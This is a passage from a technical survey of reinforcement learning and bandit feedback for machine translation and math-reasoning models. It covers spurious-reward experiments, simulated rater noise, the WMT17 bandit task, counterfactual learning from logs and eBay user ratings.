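Their model has three possible outputs, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5. The probabilities are $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1-\theta-2\theta^2$, so the expected reward is

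$$R(\theta) = \theta + 0.5\,(1-\theta-2\theta^2) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\theta - \theta^2$$

which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. With two samples per step, minimum risk training instead settles at about 0.295. The error comes from the rescaling. If a sample contains only the first and third outputs, the method compares those two and ignores what a change in $\theta$ does to the second. The true gradient takes all three into account. Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the error.

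The reduction in expected reward in this example is tiny, from 0.5625 to 0.5605 at 0.295. The proof shows that minimum risk training lacks a guarantee that REINFORCE has, but not that real systems lose much as a result. Comparing candidates only with one another may even help, because words that weren't sampled keep their probability. The method also gives unlikely candidates more weight than REINFORCE does, so it may learn more from a rare good one.

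### Simulations and a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues simulated a single word choice to see how slowly a high-reward word becomes more probable. The vocabulary had 30,715 words and word fragments, and the starting probabilities came from a real translation model. The target word had a reward of 2, the ten words that were most probable at the start had a reward of 1, and all others had a reward of 0.

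REINFORCE moved the target into first place within 100,000 steps only if the target started in second. If the target started below fourth, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps, which is about how many the researchers estimate real training takes. Minimum risk training also worked when the target started in second place but worked poorly when it started in third, and it sharpened the probabilities much less than REINFORCE did.

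The simulation made learning easier in some ways than it is in real training. The reward had no noise, and the learning rate was about a thousand times the usual one. But no reward was negative, so each time the policy sampled an output that was already probable, the update reinforced it. Centring the rewards on zero made the simulations converge faster.

The real translation model ranked the reference word first in about two-thirds of positions. In about half of the rest, it ranked the word fourth or lower, and the simulations suggest that reinforcement learning can't raise a word from that low to first place. This count treats the reference word as the only right answer, so a model that prefers a good synonym appears to need more correction than it does.

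The researchers then trained a German–English system with REINFORCE, using data on which it had already had supervised training. These were the results:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 30.31 |
| REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward | 30.73 |
| REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 | 30.72 |

Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84. With the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the model's word probabilities fell from 3.45 to 2.82. This means the policy had become sharper, putting more of its probability on a few words.

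The constant-reward run is strong evidence that this system's gain did not depend on the reward, but weaker evidence that sharpening caused the gain. If training had only made each top-ranked word more probable, greedy translations would not have changed. Some words must have changed rank, and in both runs more reference words ended up in first place and fewer in second. Training with a constant reward also amounts to supervised training on the model's own sampled outputs, so the extra training may have helped in some other way.

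Choshen and colleagues had another reason to suspect sharpening. The system stopped improving when they subtracted a constant from the reward to bring its average to zero. In theory, the subtraction should have made learning faster, but it also removes the steady reinforcement of whatever outputs the policy samples, and that reinforcement causes sharpening under a constant reward.

### The reply: training on a new kind of text

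This system practised on data it had already been trained on, so it had little left to learn from the reward. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) therefore compared familiar data with a new domain. They first used supervised learning to train one German–English model on 159,392 sentence pairs from TED talks and another on 3.9 million pairs from the WMT15 translation contest. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on the TED talks, which were new only to the second model. In this stage, each model received the BLEU score of its translation as a reward, but not the reference translation itself.

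These are the BLEU scores on test talks, using beam search with a beam of five:

| Training | Familiar data | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| – rewards rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| – with a baseline reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| – with a baseline reward and slightly less random sampling | 34.51 | 24.86 |
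| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the talks' references | – | 29.38 |

On familiar data, no method gained much more than half a point, except that minimum risk training gained a full point with greedy generation. On the new domain, the best policy gradient method gained 4.5 points and minimum risk training gained 6.7, respectively half and three-quarters of the improvement from supervised training on the references.

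On the new domain, a constant reward made the translations worse at the learning rate of the other runs and gained only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate. It still sharpened the policy more than any other reward did, raising the average probability of the most likely word by 115%, compared with 89% for the ordinary policy gradient. The average probability of the reference word fell by 0.12, whereas it rose by about 0.10 with BLEU rewards. Sharpening therefore can't explain the gains on the new domain.

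Negative rewards nearly doubled the gain there, from 2.3 to 4.2 points. They came from subtracting a baseline reward, which lets training discourage below-average translations. In the committee example, the average reward approaches 0.5 as the model chooses "convene" more and more often. Further draws of "convene" then have almost no effect if a baseline is subtracted, but without one, each draw takes a little more probability from "meet".

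The role of exploration, which means trying outputs the model doesn't favour, is less clear. Kiegeland and Kreutzer controlled it with the sampling temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the sampled outputs more varied, and one below 1 makes them less so. On familiar data, a temperature of 1.2 moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks, so low-ranked words can rise, but it didn't improve BLEU with beam search. On the new domain, the plain policy gradient scored 21.58 at a temperature of 1.2 and 23.82 at 0.8. The model was weaker on these texts, so its unusual choices were probably bad more often than good. Minimum risk training, which explores by comparing five translations of the same sentence, did far better than any method that sampled only one.

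The two papers are compatible on most points. Choshen and colleagues were right that a rise in BLEU after reinforcement learning doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything, and that the method depends on a good starting model. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that all these methods would fail from a random start. But the new-domain results contradict the broader suspicion that rewards hardly matter in translation. The effect of the reward depends on whether the feedback contains something the model has not already learned.

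Google's 2016 experiment also used familiar data and had no constant-reward control, so some of its gain in BLEU may not have come from the reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's evidence is limited too, because they measured success with the same metric they used as the reward, and nobody rated the translations. The reference translations they used to compute the reward would also have worked better as supervised training data. Reinforcement learning is more useful when people can score translations but nobody has written a reference.

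### Coin-toss rewards in mathematics training

The question came back in 2025 with much larger gains. Developers had begun training language models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried much worse rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. It started with 49.4% of the problems right on MATH-500, a standard test:

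| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The training algorithm was GRPO, which subtracts a baseline from each reward. This cancels a constant reward, so the control has to be a reward decided by coin toss, which rewards and penalizes correct answers equally often.

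Shao and colleagues explained the result with a new version of the sharpening argument. GRPO makes several updates from one batch of answers, and a rule called clipping stops it from reinforcing a word further once the word's probability has risen by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A word that starts at 50% reaches its limit at 60%, but a word that starts at 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so clipping doesn't limit its increase. As a result, random rewards can favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

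This model had a useful habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, which it did in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, but those answers were right more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked such a useful habit, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

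When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, the gain was no longer reliable, though accuracy in individual runs could still rise or fall a lot. Other researchers disputed the role of clipping. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary update's. Entropy rose without clipping and fell with it, yet accuracy could improve either way, so sharpening was not necessary for a gain. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised accuracy in one run and lowered it in another, so a handful of runs could support either side. Two algorithms that follow the true policy gradient more closely left accuracy flat, as theory predicts.

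Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of their training. If $n$ of $G$ answers to a problem are correct, random rewards lose on average

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

of the push towards correct answers that accurate rewards would give. For 16 answers this is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only two are correct, so the formula alone doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. The average push that remains is zero in every case. The argument may explain why a strong model suffers little harm, but it doesn't explain a gain.

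A simpler possibility is that the model had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It reproduced none of the problems on a test from May 2025, after its release. On new arithmetic problems the researchers generated, correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain.

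Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score was low partly because the model received its questions in a chat format. Without that format, the model did about as well before training as it did after training on random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to several papers of this kind, whose starting scores differed from those in official or standardized evaluations. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model getting used to a format.

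Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues found gains in a Llama model further trained on a stronger model's reasoning, although it too may have seen MATH-500. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it used newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training on web text and one from shortly after the start of a further stage with more specialized data. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each, so the difference in their gains must come from the models. With answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7.

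The best of these runs raised the later version's accuracy from 13.5% to 80%, but the averages are a fairer measure, because random rewards push each run in a different direction and picking the best one requires knowing the correct answers. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction contains no answers, so it probably helped by prompting the model to produce mathematical reasoning that chance rewards could then reinforce.

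*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause of the gains still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. *Mirage or Method?* argues that most of the results fit one condition, that gains from faulty rewards depend on whether the model can already solve the task given several attempts. Choshen and colleagues had found much the same in translation, where a word could become the model's first choice only if it started near the top of the ranking.

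## Translation from a single score per sentence: simulated feedback (2016 to 2017)

Facebook users could rate the machine translation of a post from one to five stars, even though the post had no reference translation. In 2016 and 2017, researchers at Heidelberg University and the University of Maryland simulated this kind of feedback. A program compared each translation with a reference that the learning system never saw, and returned a BLEU-like score in place of a user's rating.

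The system produces one translation of a source sentence and receives one score for it before going on to the next sentence. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) illustrates how little information this provides. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about $10^{94}$ possible translations, and the system receives a score for only one. Minimum risk training, by contrast, scored up to 100 translations of each sentence.

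Simulation makes such experiments inexpensive and repeatable. But the simulated feedback misses every aspect of quality that BLEU misses, and the researchers also measured success with BLEU. The experiments can therefore show whether one number per sentence is enough to learn from, but not whether readers would like the resulting translations.

### Learning from the loss of one translation

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) named the setting in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*. "Structured" means an output consists of many interdependent parts, such as the words of a sentence, so there are far too many possible outputs to treat each as a separate lever on a slot machine.

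In their phrase-based system, a softmax turned each candidate's weighted feature sum, $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, into a probability $p_w$. The loss $\Delta(y)$ was 1 minus the sentence's BLEU score, and training minimized the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}[\Delta(y)]$. After drawing a translation $\tilde y$ and receiving its loss, the system changes its weights by

$$w \leftarrow w - \gamma\,\Delta(\tilde y)\,\Big(\phi(x,\tilde y) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\big[\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

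where $\gamma$ is the step size. The bracket compares the features of the drawn translation with the model's average for that sentence. Every update moves the weights away from the translation just drawn, and moves them further if the loss was high.

Suppose one feature is the number of words, and the model's average is 10. A 12-word translation with a loss of 0.6 changes the weight for length by $-0.6 \times 2 = -1.2$ steps. An 8-word translation with a loss of 0.7 changes it by $-0.7 \times (-2) = +1.4$ steps. Together the two updates raise the weight by 0.2 steps, so the system shifts toward longer translations, which had the lower loss. This update rule is REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward and a baseline fixed at 1.

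Sokolov and colleagues took a French–English system tuned on European Parliament debates and used bandit learning to adapt it to news commentary, which raised BLEU from 25.79 to 27.05. MERT tuned the same 15 weights on references for 1,057 news sentences and reached 28.54. The bandit learner made 100 passes through 43,194 sentences, so it used up to 4.3 million scores, or about 4,000 for each reference MERT used.

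### Comparing two translations

In *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues introduced two other objectives. One only needs the user to say which of two translations is better. The system draws the first from its usual probabilities and the second from a copy of itself with the sign of every weight reversed, which favours the translations that the system ranks lowest. If the user prefers the second, the system has ranked the pair wrongly and changes its weights. Otherwise, the weights stay the same.

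The other objective is a form of cross-entropy. It treats every drawn translation as a reference, weighted by its score $1-\Delta$ divided by its probability. The division stops the system from learning mostly about translations it already draws often. It also makes the objective convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Standard theory predicts faster learning for convex objectives.

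Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, compared the three objectives on the same move from parliament to news, with a different phrase-based system that had about 200,000 active features:

| Training | Feedback | BLEU | Rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | – | 26.5 | – |
| Expected loss | one score | 26.7 | 370,000 |
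| Cross-entropy | one score | 27.1 | 281,000 |
| Pairwise preference | which of two is better | 27.3 | 115,000 |
| Tuned on news | references | 28.3 | – |

Preferences gave the best result with the least feedback, even though each round requires the user to read two translations. Pairwise updates also varied least. The cross-entropy objective did not learn as fast as the theory suggested because dividing by a small probability makes some updates very large. Even after the researchers capped the multiplier at 200, its updates varied over 100,000 times as much as those for the expected loss at equal step sizes.

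These gains are small in absolute terms, since even the references added only 1.8 points. Neural models had more room to improve.

### The same objectives in a neural model

Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, gave a French–English network supervised training on 1.6 million sentences from the European Parliament. They then adapted it to news commentary and to TED talks, using Google's GLEU as the simulated rating. The BLEU scores for models that build rare words from fragments were:

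| Training | News commentary | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.20 | 24.35 |
| Pairwise preference | 28.99 | 24.59 |
| Expected loss | 30.09 | 28.54 |
| Expected loss with a baseline reward | 31.28 | 30.24 |
| Supervised, on references | 33.31 | 32.81 |

The supervised model for news continued training from the starting model, while the one for talks trained only on talks. The best bandit learner gained 4.08 points on news and 5.89 on talks, closing well over half the gap to the supervised models. The baseline reward, a running average of past scores, accounts for more than a point of each gain.

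The best results took about 750,000 scores in each domain. Because the news collection has only 40,000 sentences, the simulated user scored about 19 different translations of each one, which few real users would do. Supervised training needed four passes through the references.

Pairwise learning again needed little feedback. With only about 8,000 comparisons, it gained 1.79 points on news, but it hardly improved translations of the talks. Finding a suitable second translation was difficult. Drawing every word from the reversed probabilities produced gibberish, so Kreutzer and colleagues reversed them for one randomly chosen word and drew the others normally. The user then compared two translations of similar quality.

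The model also lost less of its earlier ability when it learned from scores. Its BLEU score on parliamentary debates fell from 31.81 to 27.14 after supervised training on news, but only to 29.88 after bandit learning with the baseline reward.

### Coarse, erratic and harsh raters

All these simulated users gave exact, consistent scores. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to test more realistic ratings, but first they needed an algorithm that could learn without references. They tried the Montréal actor-critic method and could not get reasonable results, because its critic relied on having the reference and a reward after every word.

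They replaced it with a critic that estimates the expected final score from the source sentence and the words written so far, which is easier than valuing every possible next word. This estimate serves as the baseline reward, as in MIXER, but it comes from a separate network the size of a translation model rather than a small linear model. This approach is called advantage actor-critic, or A2C.

The researchers trained German–English and Chinese–English models on TED talks with references, then made one pass through about 165,000 practice sentences with scores alone. For comparison, they also made a pass through the same sentences with references:

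| Test | Start | After scores | After references |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, practice sentences | 38.26 | +2.82 | +0.07 |
| German, new sentences | 24.94 | +1.82 | +1.48 |
| Chinese, practice sentences | 32.79 | +1.08 | +0.36 |
| Chinese, new sentences | 13.73 | +0.86 | +1.18 |

The rows for practice sentences show averages of single-sentence BLEU scores, while the other rows show BLEU computed over a whole test set, so their levels are not comparable.

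Training on scores seems to beat training on references on three of the four tests, but the comparison is unfair to references. More than 95% of the practice sentences had already appeared in the supervised training, so the model had little left to learn from their references. The later dispute over constant rewards also applies here, since rewards may matter least on familiar data. The practice figures are especially doubtful because they measure translations sampled at random from the model's probabilities, and such scores can rise simply because the model puts more probability on translations that were already likely. With a weakly trained German model as the starting point, training on scores added 7.07 points on practice sentences but only 1.61 on new ones, where the model wrote its most probable words, while training on references added 3.94 points on the new sentences.

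Nguyen and colleagues then distorted the scores in three ways. To imitate star ratings, they rounded each score $s$ to one of $g+1$ levels:

$$s' = \frac{\text{round}(g\,s)}{g}$$

With $g = 5$, a score of 0.43 becomes 0.4. With $g = 1$, every score becomes 0 or 1, like a thumbs down or thumbs up. Six or more levels worked as well as exact scores. Fewer levels reduced the gain, but even with two levels the models improved by at least a point on the practice sentences.

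The researchers imitated disagreement between raters using data on 7,200 translations, each rated from 0 to 100 by several Mechanical Turk workers. The workers agreed about very good and very bad translations but not about mediocre ones. If a translation averaged 50, individual ratings could easily fall between 20 and 80. The researchers approximated the spread of the ratings with one straight line rising from about 0 at the bottom of the scale to about 33 in the middle, and another falling back to 0 at the top. They then added random noise of that size to the simulated ratings. Noise with a fifth of the human variance did no harm. Noise with the full human variance cut the gain on practice sentences by about 30%, and more noise cut it further, although the models still improved.

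To simulate harsh and generous raters, they raised the score to a power, $s' = s^{\rho}$. A harsh rater with $\rho = 4$ turns 0.3 into 0.008, and a generous one with $\rho = 0.25$ turns it into 0.74. Most settings kept at least 90% of the gain. Only extreme harshness did serious damage, up to 35% for Chinese, because it pushed nearly all scores close to zero.

Noise was the most harmful distortion, reducing the gain by almost a third at the noise level measured in real raters. The paper's introduction says that realistic distortions cause no significant loss, but that fits the results for coarse and skewed ratings better than those for noisy ones.

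None of the distortions makes a rater consistently prefer a worse translation. Rounding scores can create ties but never reverses their order, raising them to a power preserves it, and random noise averages out. A real rater who always favours fluent sentences over accurate ones would make errors that more feedback would not average out. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their noise depends only on a translation's score, while real disagreement probably also depends on the sentence.

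### A contest with product descriptions

Amazon and Heidelberg University ran a public test at the WMT 2017 translation contest. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*. A web service sent out German product descriptions one sentence at a time. Each system had to return an English translation before it could see the next sentence, and it got one score for that translation, with no second try. WMT (2017) had announced a reward that combined several quality measures, but the service used sentence-level BLEU against a hidden reference. The service also returned scores immediately, whereas real ratings can arrive late. *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025) develops algorithms with theoretical guarantees for delayed feedback.

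Participants could practise on 40,000 sentences before the main run of 1,297,974. They had to build their starting systems from other material, such as parliamentary debates and news. The product descriptions were much shorter, averaging under 7 words against 23 in the training data, and were full of sizes, part numbers and brand names. The references came from Amazon's editors, who often rewrote the text for shoppers. For "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" (burning time: at least 40 hours), the reference was "40 hour minimum burn time".

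The contest ranked systems by total reward over the whole run, so early mistakes counted as much as later successes. Dividing by the number of sentences gives the average score:

| System | Learned from scores | Total reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, neural with selected data | no | 248,333 | 0.191 |
| Neural, expected loss | yes | 237,663 | 0.183 |
| Phrase-based starting system | no | 229,622 | 0.177 |
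| Best phrase-based learner | yes | 225,535 | 0.174 |
| Neural starting system | no | 222,066 | 0.171 |
| Neural, expected loss with a baseline reward | yes | 212,703 | 0.164 |
| Copying the German | no | 64,482 | 0.050 |

The best system was static, meaning it did not learn from the scores. One neural learner beat its starting system by 7%, but all three phrase-based learners fell below theirs. The neural learner that used the baseline reward, which had been very useful in the earlier simulations, also did worse than its starting system. Sokolov and colleagues conclude that both kinds of learner could outperform their static versions, but the totals don't support this for the phrase-based learners.

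There was plenty to learn, since a neural model trained on the hidden references averaged 0.601. That figure is inflated, though, because the model was tested on the same sentences it had trained on.

The organizers also placed the same 4,000 sentences at 12 points in the run to track progress. The best neural learner caught up with the static systems on the average of single-sentence scores, but the static systems stayed ahead throughout on BLEU computed over all 4,000 sentences. Some learners' BLEU scores fell even as their single-sentence scores rose. Nakov and colleagues had found a similar mismatch when tuning on single sentences.

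Maryland's winning entry relied on choosing better training data. Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*, collected German product descriptions from the service and trained one language model on them and another on the general data. They used the two models to select the general sentences most like product descriptions, then trained the translator on those. With the best setting, this raised BLEU on the practice service from 18.70 to 20.16. The method required source sentences in advance but no scores.

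They then added A2C. To explore, the system had to sample words instead of choosing the most probable ones, which at first lowered its score by about 3 BLEU points. It took about 40,000 scored sentences to recover. That figure may be optimistic, because the critic had already trained on 320,000 scored translations from the same practice service. In the main run, a programming error sent some translations back in the wrong order, so the reinforcement learning result from that run is incomplete.

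The French laboratory LIMSI reported a clear failure. Wisniewski (2017), in *LIMSI Submission for WMT'17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning*, trained a linear model to predict the reward of a translation and used its predictions to choose among candidates. A standard bandit algorithm, UCB1, decided for each sentence whether to use this adapted system or the original. It picks the option with the highest value of

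$$\bar r_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the average reward of system $j$ so far, $n_j$ is how often it has been used, and $t$ is the number of sentences so far. The second term gives a neglected system another chance. UCB1 chose the original system 91% of the time, and the combination still earned less on the practice data (6,534) than using the original throughout (6,970).

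The rewards help explain this. The system received 0.009 for translating "einfach genial und absolut cool !" as "simply brilliant and totally cool !", and a perfect 1.0 for copying a part number. The predictor could not have used any feature of these translations to determine which would score well. Its mean squared error was around 0.06, so its predictions were typically off by about 0.25, while the average reward was only about 0.17.

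### Learning from a log

The contest also showed why a company might not want its live system to learn. Exploring means showing customers worse translations, and a system that changes with every rating is hard to test before release. Companies would rather keep showing the top translation, store customers' reactions, and train a new system later. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) studied this kind of offline learning.

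If the old system had chosen its translations at random, the standard correction would be to multiply each reward by the new system's probability of showing that translation, divided by the old system's. A translation with probability 0.1 under the old system and 0.3 under the new one would count three times. Weighting every reward this way gives an unbiased estimate of how the new system would have done. But a system that always shows its top translation gives it a probability of 1 and every other translation 0, so the other translations have no recorded rewards to reweight.

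The naive approach is to leave out the correction. For a log of $n$ translations with rewards $r_t$, and with $p_t$ for the probability that the new system gives to the logged translation, it maximizes

$$V_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,p_t$$

Consider a log with two entries, a good translation A of one sentence with a reward of 0.9 and a bad translation B of another sentence with a reward of 0.1:

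| Probability of A | Probability of B | Naive objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |

The naive objective is highest when the system is certain to repeat both translations. A and B translate different sentences, so making B more likely doesn't make A less likely, and it always adds a little reward. Other translations of B's sentence might be much better, but they count as zero because they are not in the log. The same happens with any log in which all rewards are positive.

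The reweighted objective makes the logged translations compete by dividing by their total probability:

$$V_{\text{rew}} = \frac{\sum_t r_t\,p_t}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial V_{\text{rew}}}{\partial p_t} = \frac{r_t - V_{\text{rew}}}{\sum_u p_u}$$

By the quotient rule, the derivative is positive only for translations whose reward exceeds $V_{\text{rew}}$, the weighted average reward in the log. Reweighting therefore acts as a baseline reward, and training now lowers the probability of B.

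It still has a flaw, which the last two rows of the table show. The objective reaches its maximum once B's probability is zero, even if the system almost never produces A. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that this holds in general. The maximum requires only that some translation with the highest reward keeps a probability above zero and that the probabilities of all translations with lower rewards drop to zero. In a larger log, the probability of a translation with a reward of 0.89 would have to drop to zero too. The objective also doesn't control where the freed probability goes, so it could go to a translation worse than B. Stopping training early limits the damage.

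The remaining correction is to train a reward estimator on the log and use its predictions, $\hat r(x,y)$. The true reward can be split into two parts, $r = c\,\hat r + (r - c\,\hat r)$, for any constant $c$. The estimator can supply the part $c\,\hat r$ for every candidate translation, logged or not. The rest is the estimator's error, which is known only for logged translations, so the reweighted average has to estimate it:

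$$V_{\text{est}} = \sum_t \frac{p_t}{\sum_u p_u}\,\big(r_t - c\,\hat r_t\big) \;+\; \frac{c}{n}\sum_t\sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x_t)\,\hat r(x_t,y)$$

The simplest choice is $c = 1$. Lawrence and colleagues also used the value of $c$ that minimizes the variance of the error term $r - c\,\hat r$. This variance is $\text{Var}(r) + c^2\,\text{Var}(\hat r) - 2c\,\text{Cov}(r,\hat r)$, and setting its derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c = \text{Cov}(r,\hat r)/\text{Var}(\hat r)$.

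In the example, if $c = 1$ and the estimator predicts the logged rewards exactly, the error term is zero. If the estimator also gives the best alternative to B a score of 0.6 and all alternatives to A less than 0.9, training moves probability from B to that alternative and raises the probability of A towards 1. This is the desired result, but it depends on the estimator being right about a translation that nobody has rated.

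Lawrence and colleagues tested these objectives on phrase-based systems, again with BLEU as the simulated rating:

| Training | German–English, TED talks | French–English, news |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighted | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| With reward estimator, $c = 1$ | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| With reward estimator, best $c$ | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuned on references | +2.82 | +2.81 |

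The logs held one scored translation for each of 122,000 sentences from talks and 30,000 from news. On the talks, the best method achieved about 70% of the gain from references. The estimator's average prediction was within 0.7 BLEU points of the true average on both datasets, but its predictions for single translations were off by 15 points on the talks and 11 on news.

A log of randomly drawn translations gave almost the same result on the talks, a gain of 2.09 points. This is surprising because learning from a log normally requires that the old system tried alternatives. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the variety of source sentences provided those alternatives. A system that always shows its top translation may still translate the German "Bank" as "bank" in one sentence and "bench" in another, so the log contains scores for both. This explanation is plausible for systems like theirs,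 which adjusted only 12 or 14 weights shared across all sentences, but the experiments don't test it directly.

The reweighted objective was hard to use with neural models. It divides by a sum over many logged translations, and the phrase-based experiments used batches of 10,000 to 30,000 sentences to keep that sum reliable. A neural network would need too much memory to process that many sentences at once, and Lawrence and colleagues did not solve this problem.

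## eBay: star ratings and search clicks from real shoppers (2018)

The simulated raters of 2016 and 2017 could be coarse, harsh or erratic, but their scores always came from a comparison with a reference. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) at Heidelberg University and eBay used feedback from real shoppers instead. They trained a translation system on two eBay logs, one of star ratings and one of search clicks. The system learned nothing useful from the star ratings, and randomly reassigned ratings worked just as well. Shoppers' search queries improved its word choice, but most of the rise in BLEU came from the logged translations themselves.

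Both logs contain product titles that eBay's own system had translated from English into Spanish. Most titles are strings of keywords rather than sentences. A shopper who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and was asked to rate the translation out of five stars. This produced about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, and the researchers averaged these. The paper's text says that half the titles had five stars, but its list of datasets gives 40,064, or 58%.

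### What a star measured

To check the ratings, three bilingual annotators rescored 1,000 of the titles from one to five, following written instructions. Their average scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers' ratings, effectively zero. But the annotators hardly agreed with one another either. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure is strict because it penalizes a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. Even so, careful ratings from shoppers would probably have correlated poorly with such inconsistent scores, so the −0.05 doesn't prove that the shoppers rated carelessly.

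In a second, easier check, three other annotators marked whether they agreed with each of 2,000 shopper ratings. Kappa was 0.45 this time, and the majority agreed with only 42.3% of the ratings. The annotators tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. The researchers had balanced the sample, presumably across the five star levels, so it contained a larger share of low ratings than the full log. The annotators would probably have accepted more than 42.3% of the full log.

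One disputed title offered seeds for three bean varieties, "Yellow Berggold, Purple King and Green Top Crop". The Spanish translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" to the end, which turned the last two varieties into "purple and green Top Crop King". Shoppers gave the translation an average of one star and the annotators gave it 4.66. Most of the annotators in the second check called the shoppers' rating incorrect. But a shopper looking for Purple King had good reason to complain, so the experts' judgement wasn't always better.

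The shoppers had no instructions about what three or four stars meant. Some may have rated how natural the Spanish sounded, and others how well it matched the English. The photograph beside the title, the product itself or the experience of buying it could also have influenced their ratings, and a few shoppers may have given false ratings on purpose. Kreutzer and colleagues couldn't separate these influences.

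Unlike the simulated noise, some of these influences would not average out. If people give a title five stars because they like the phone case it describes, collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of how much people like the phone case.

### Training on the stars

Kreutzer and colleagues started with a model trained by supervised learning on 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles. They then applied the two offline objectives from the phrase-based experiments, one that reweights the logged translations and one that adds a reward estimator. They reweighted within small batches instead of across the whole log to make the method practical for a neural model. As a control, they repeated the reweighted training with ratings randomly assigned to titles.

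They also tried treating the logged translations as references instead of using the ratings as rewards. For this they used a loss that combined supervised training with minimum risk training, in which the reward was how closely a new translation matched the logged one.

The results on 1,000 test titles were as follows. TER counts edits per 100 reference words, so lower is better.

| Training | BLEU | TER |
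|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Stars, reweighted | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Random stars, reweighted | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Stars, with reward estimator | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Supervised, all rated titles | 31.98 | 51.08 |
| Mixed loss, all rated titles | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Mixed loss, five-star titles only | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Mixed loss, random sample of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |

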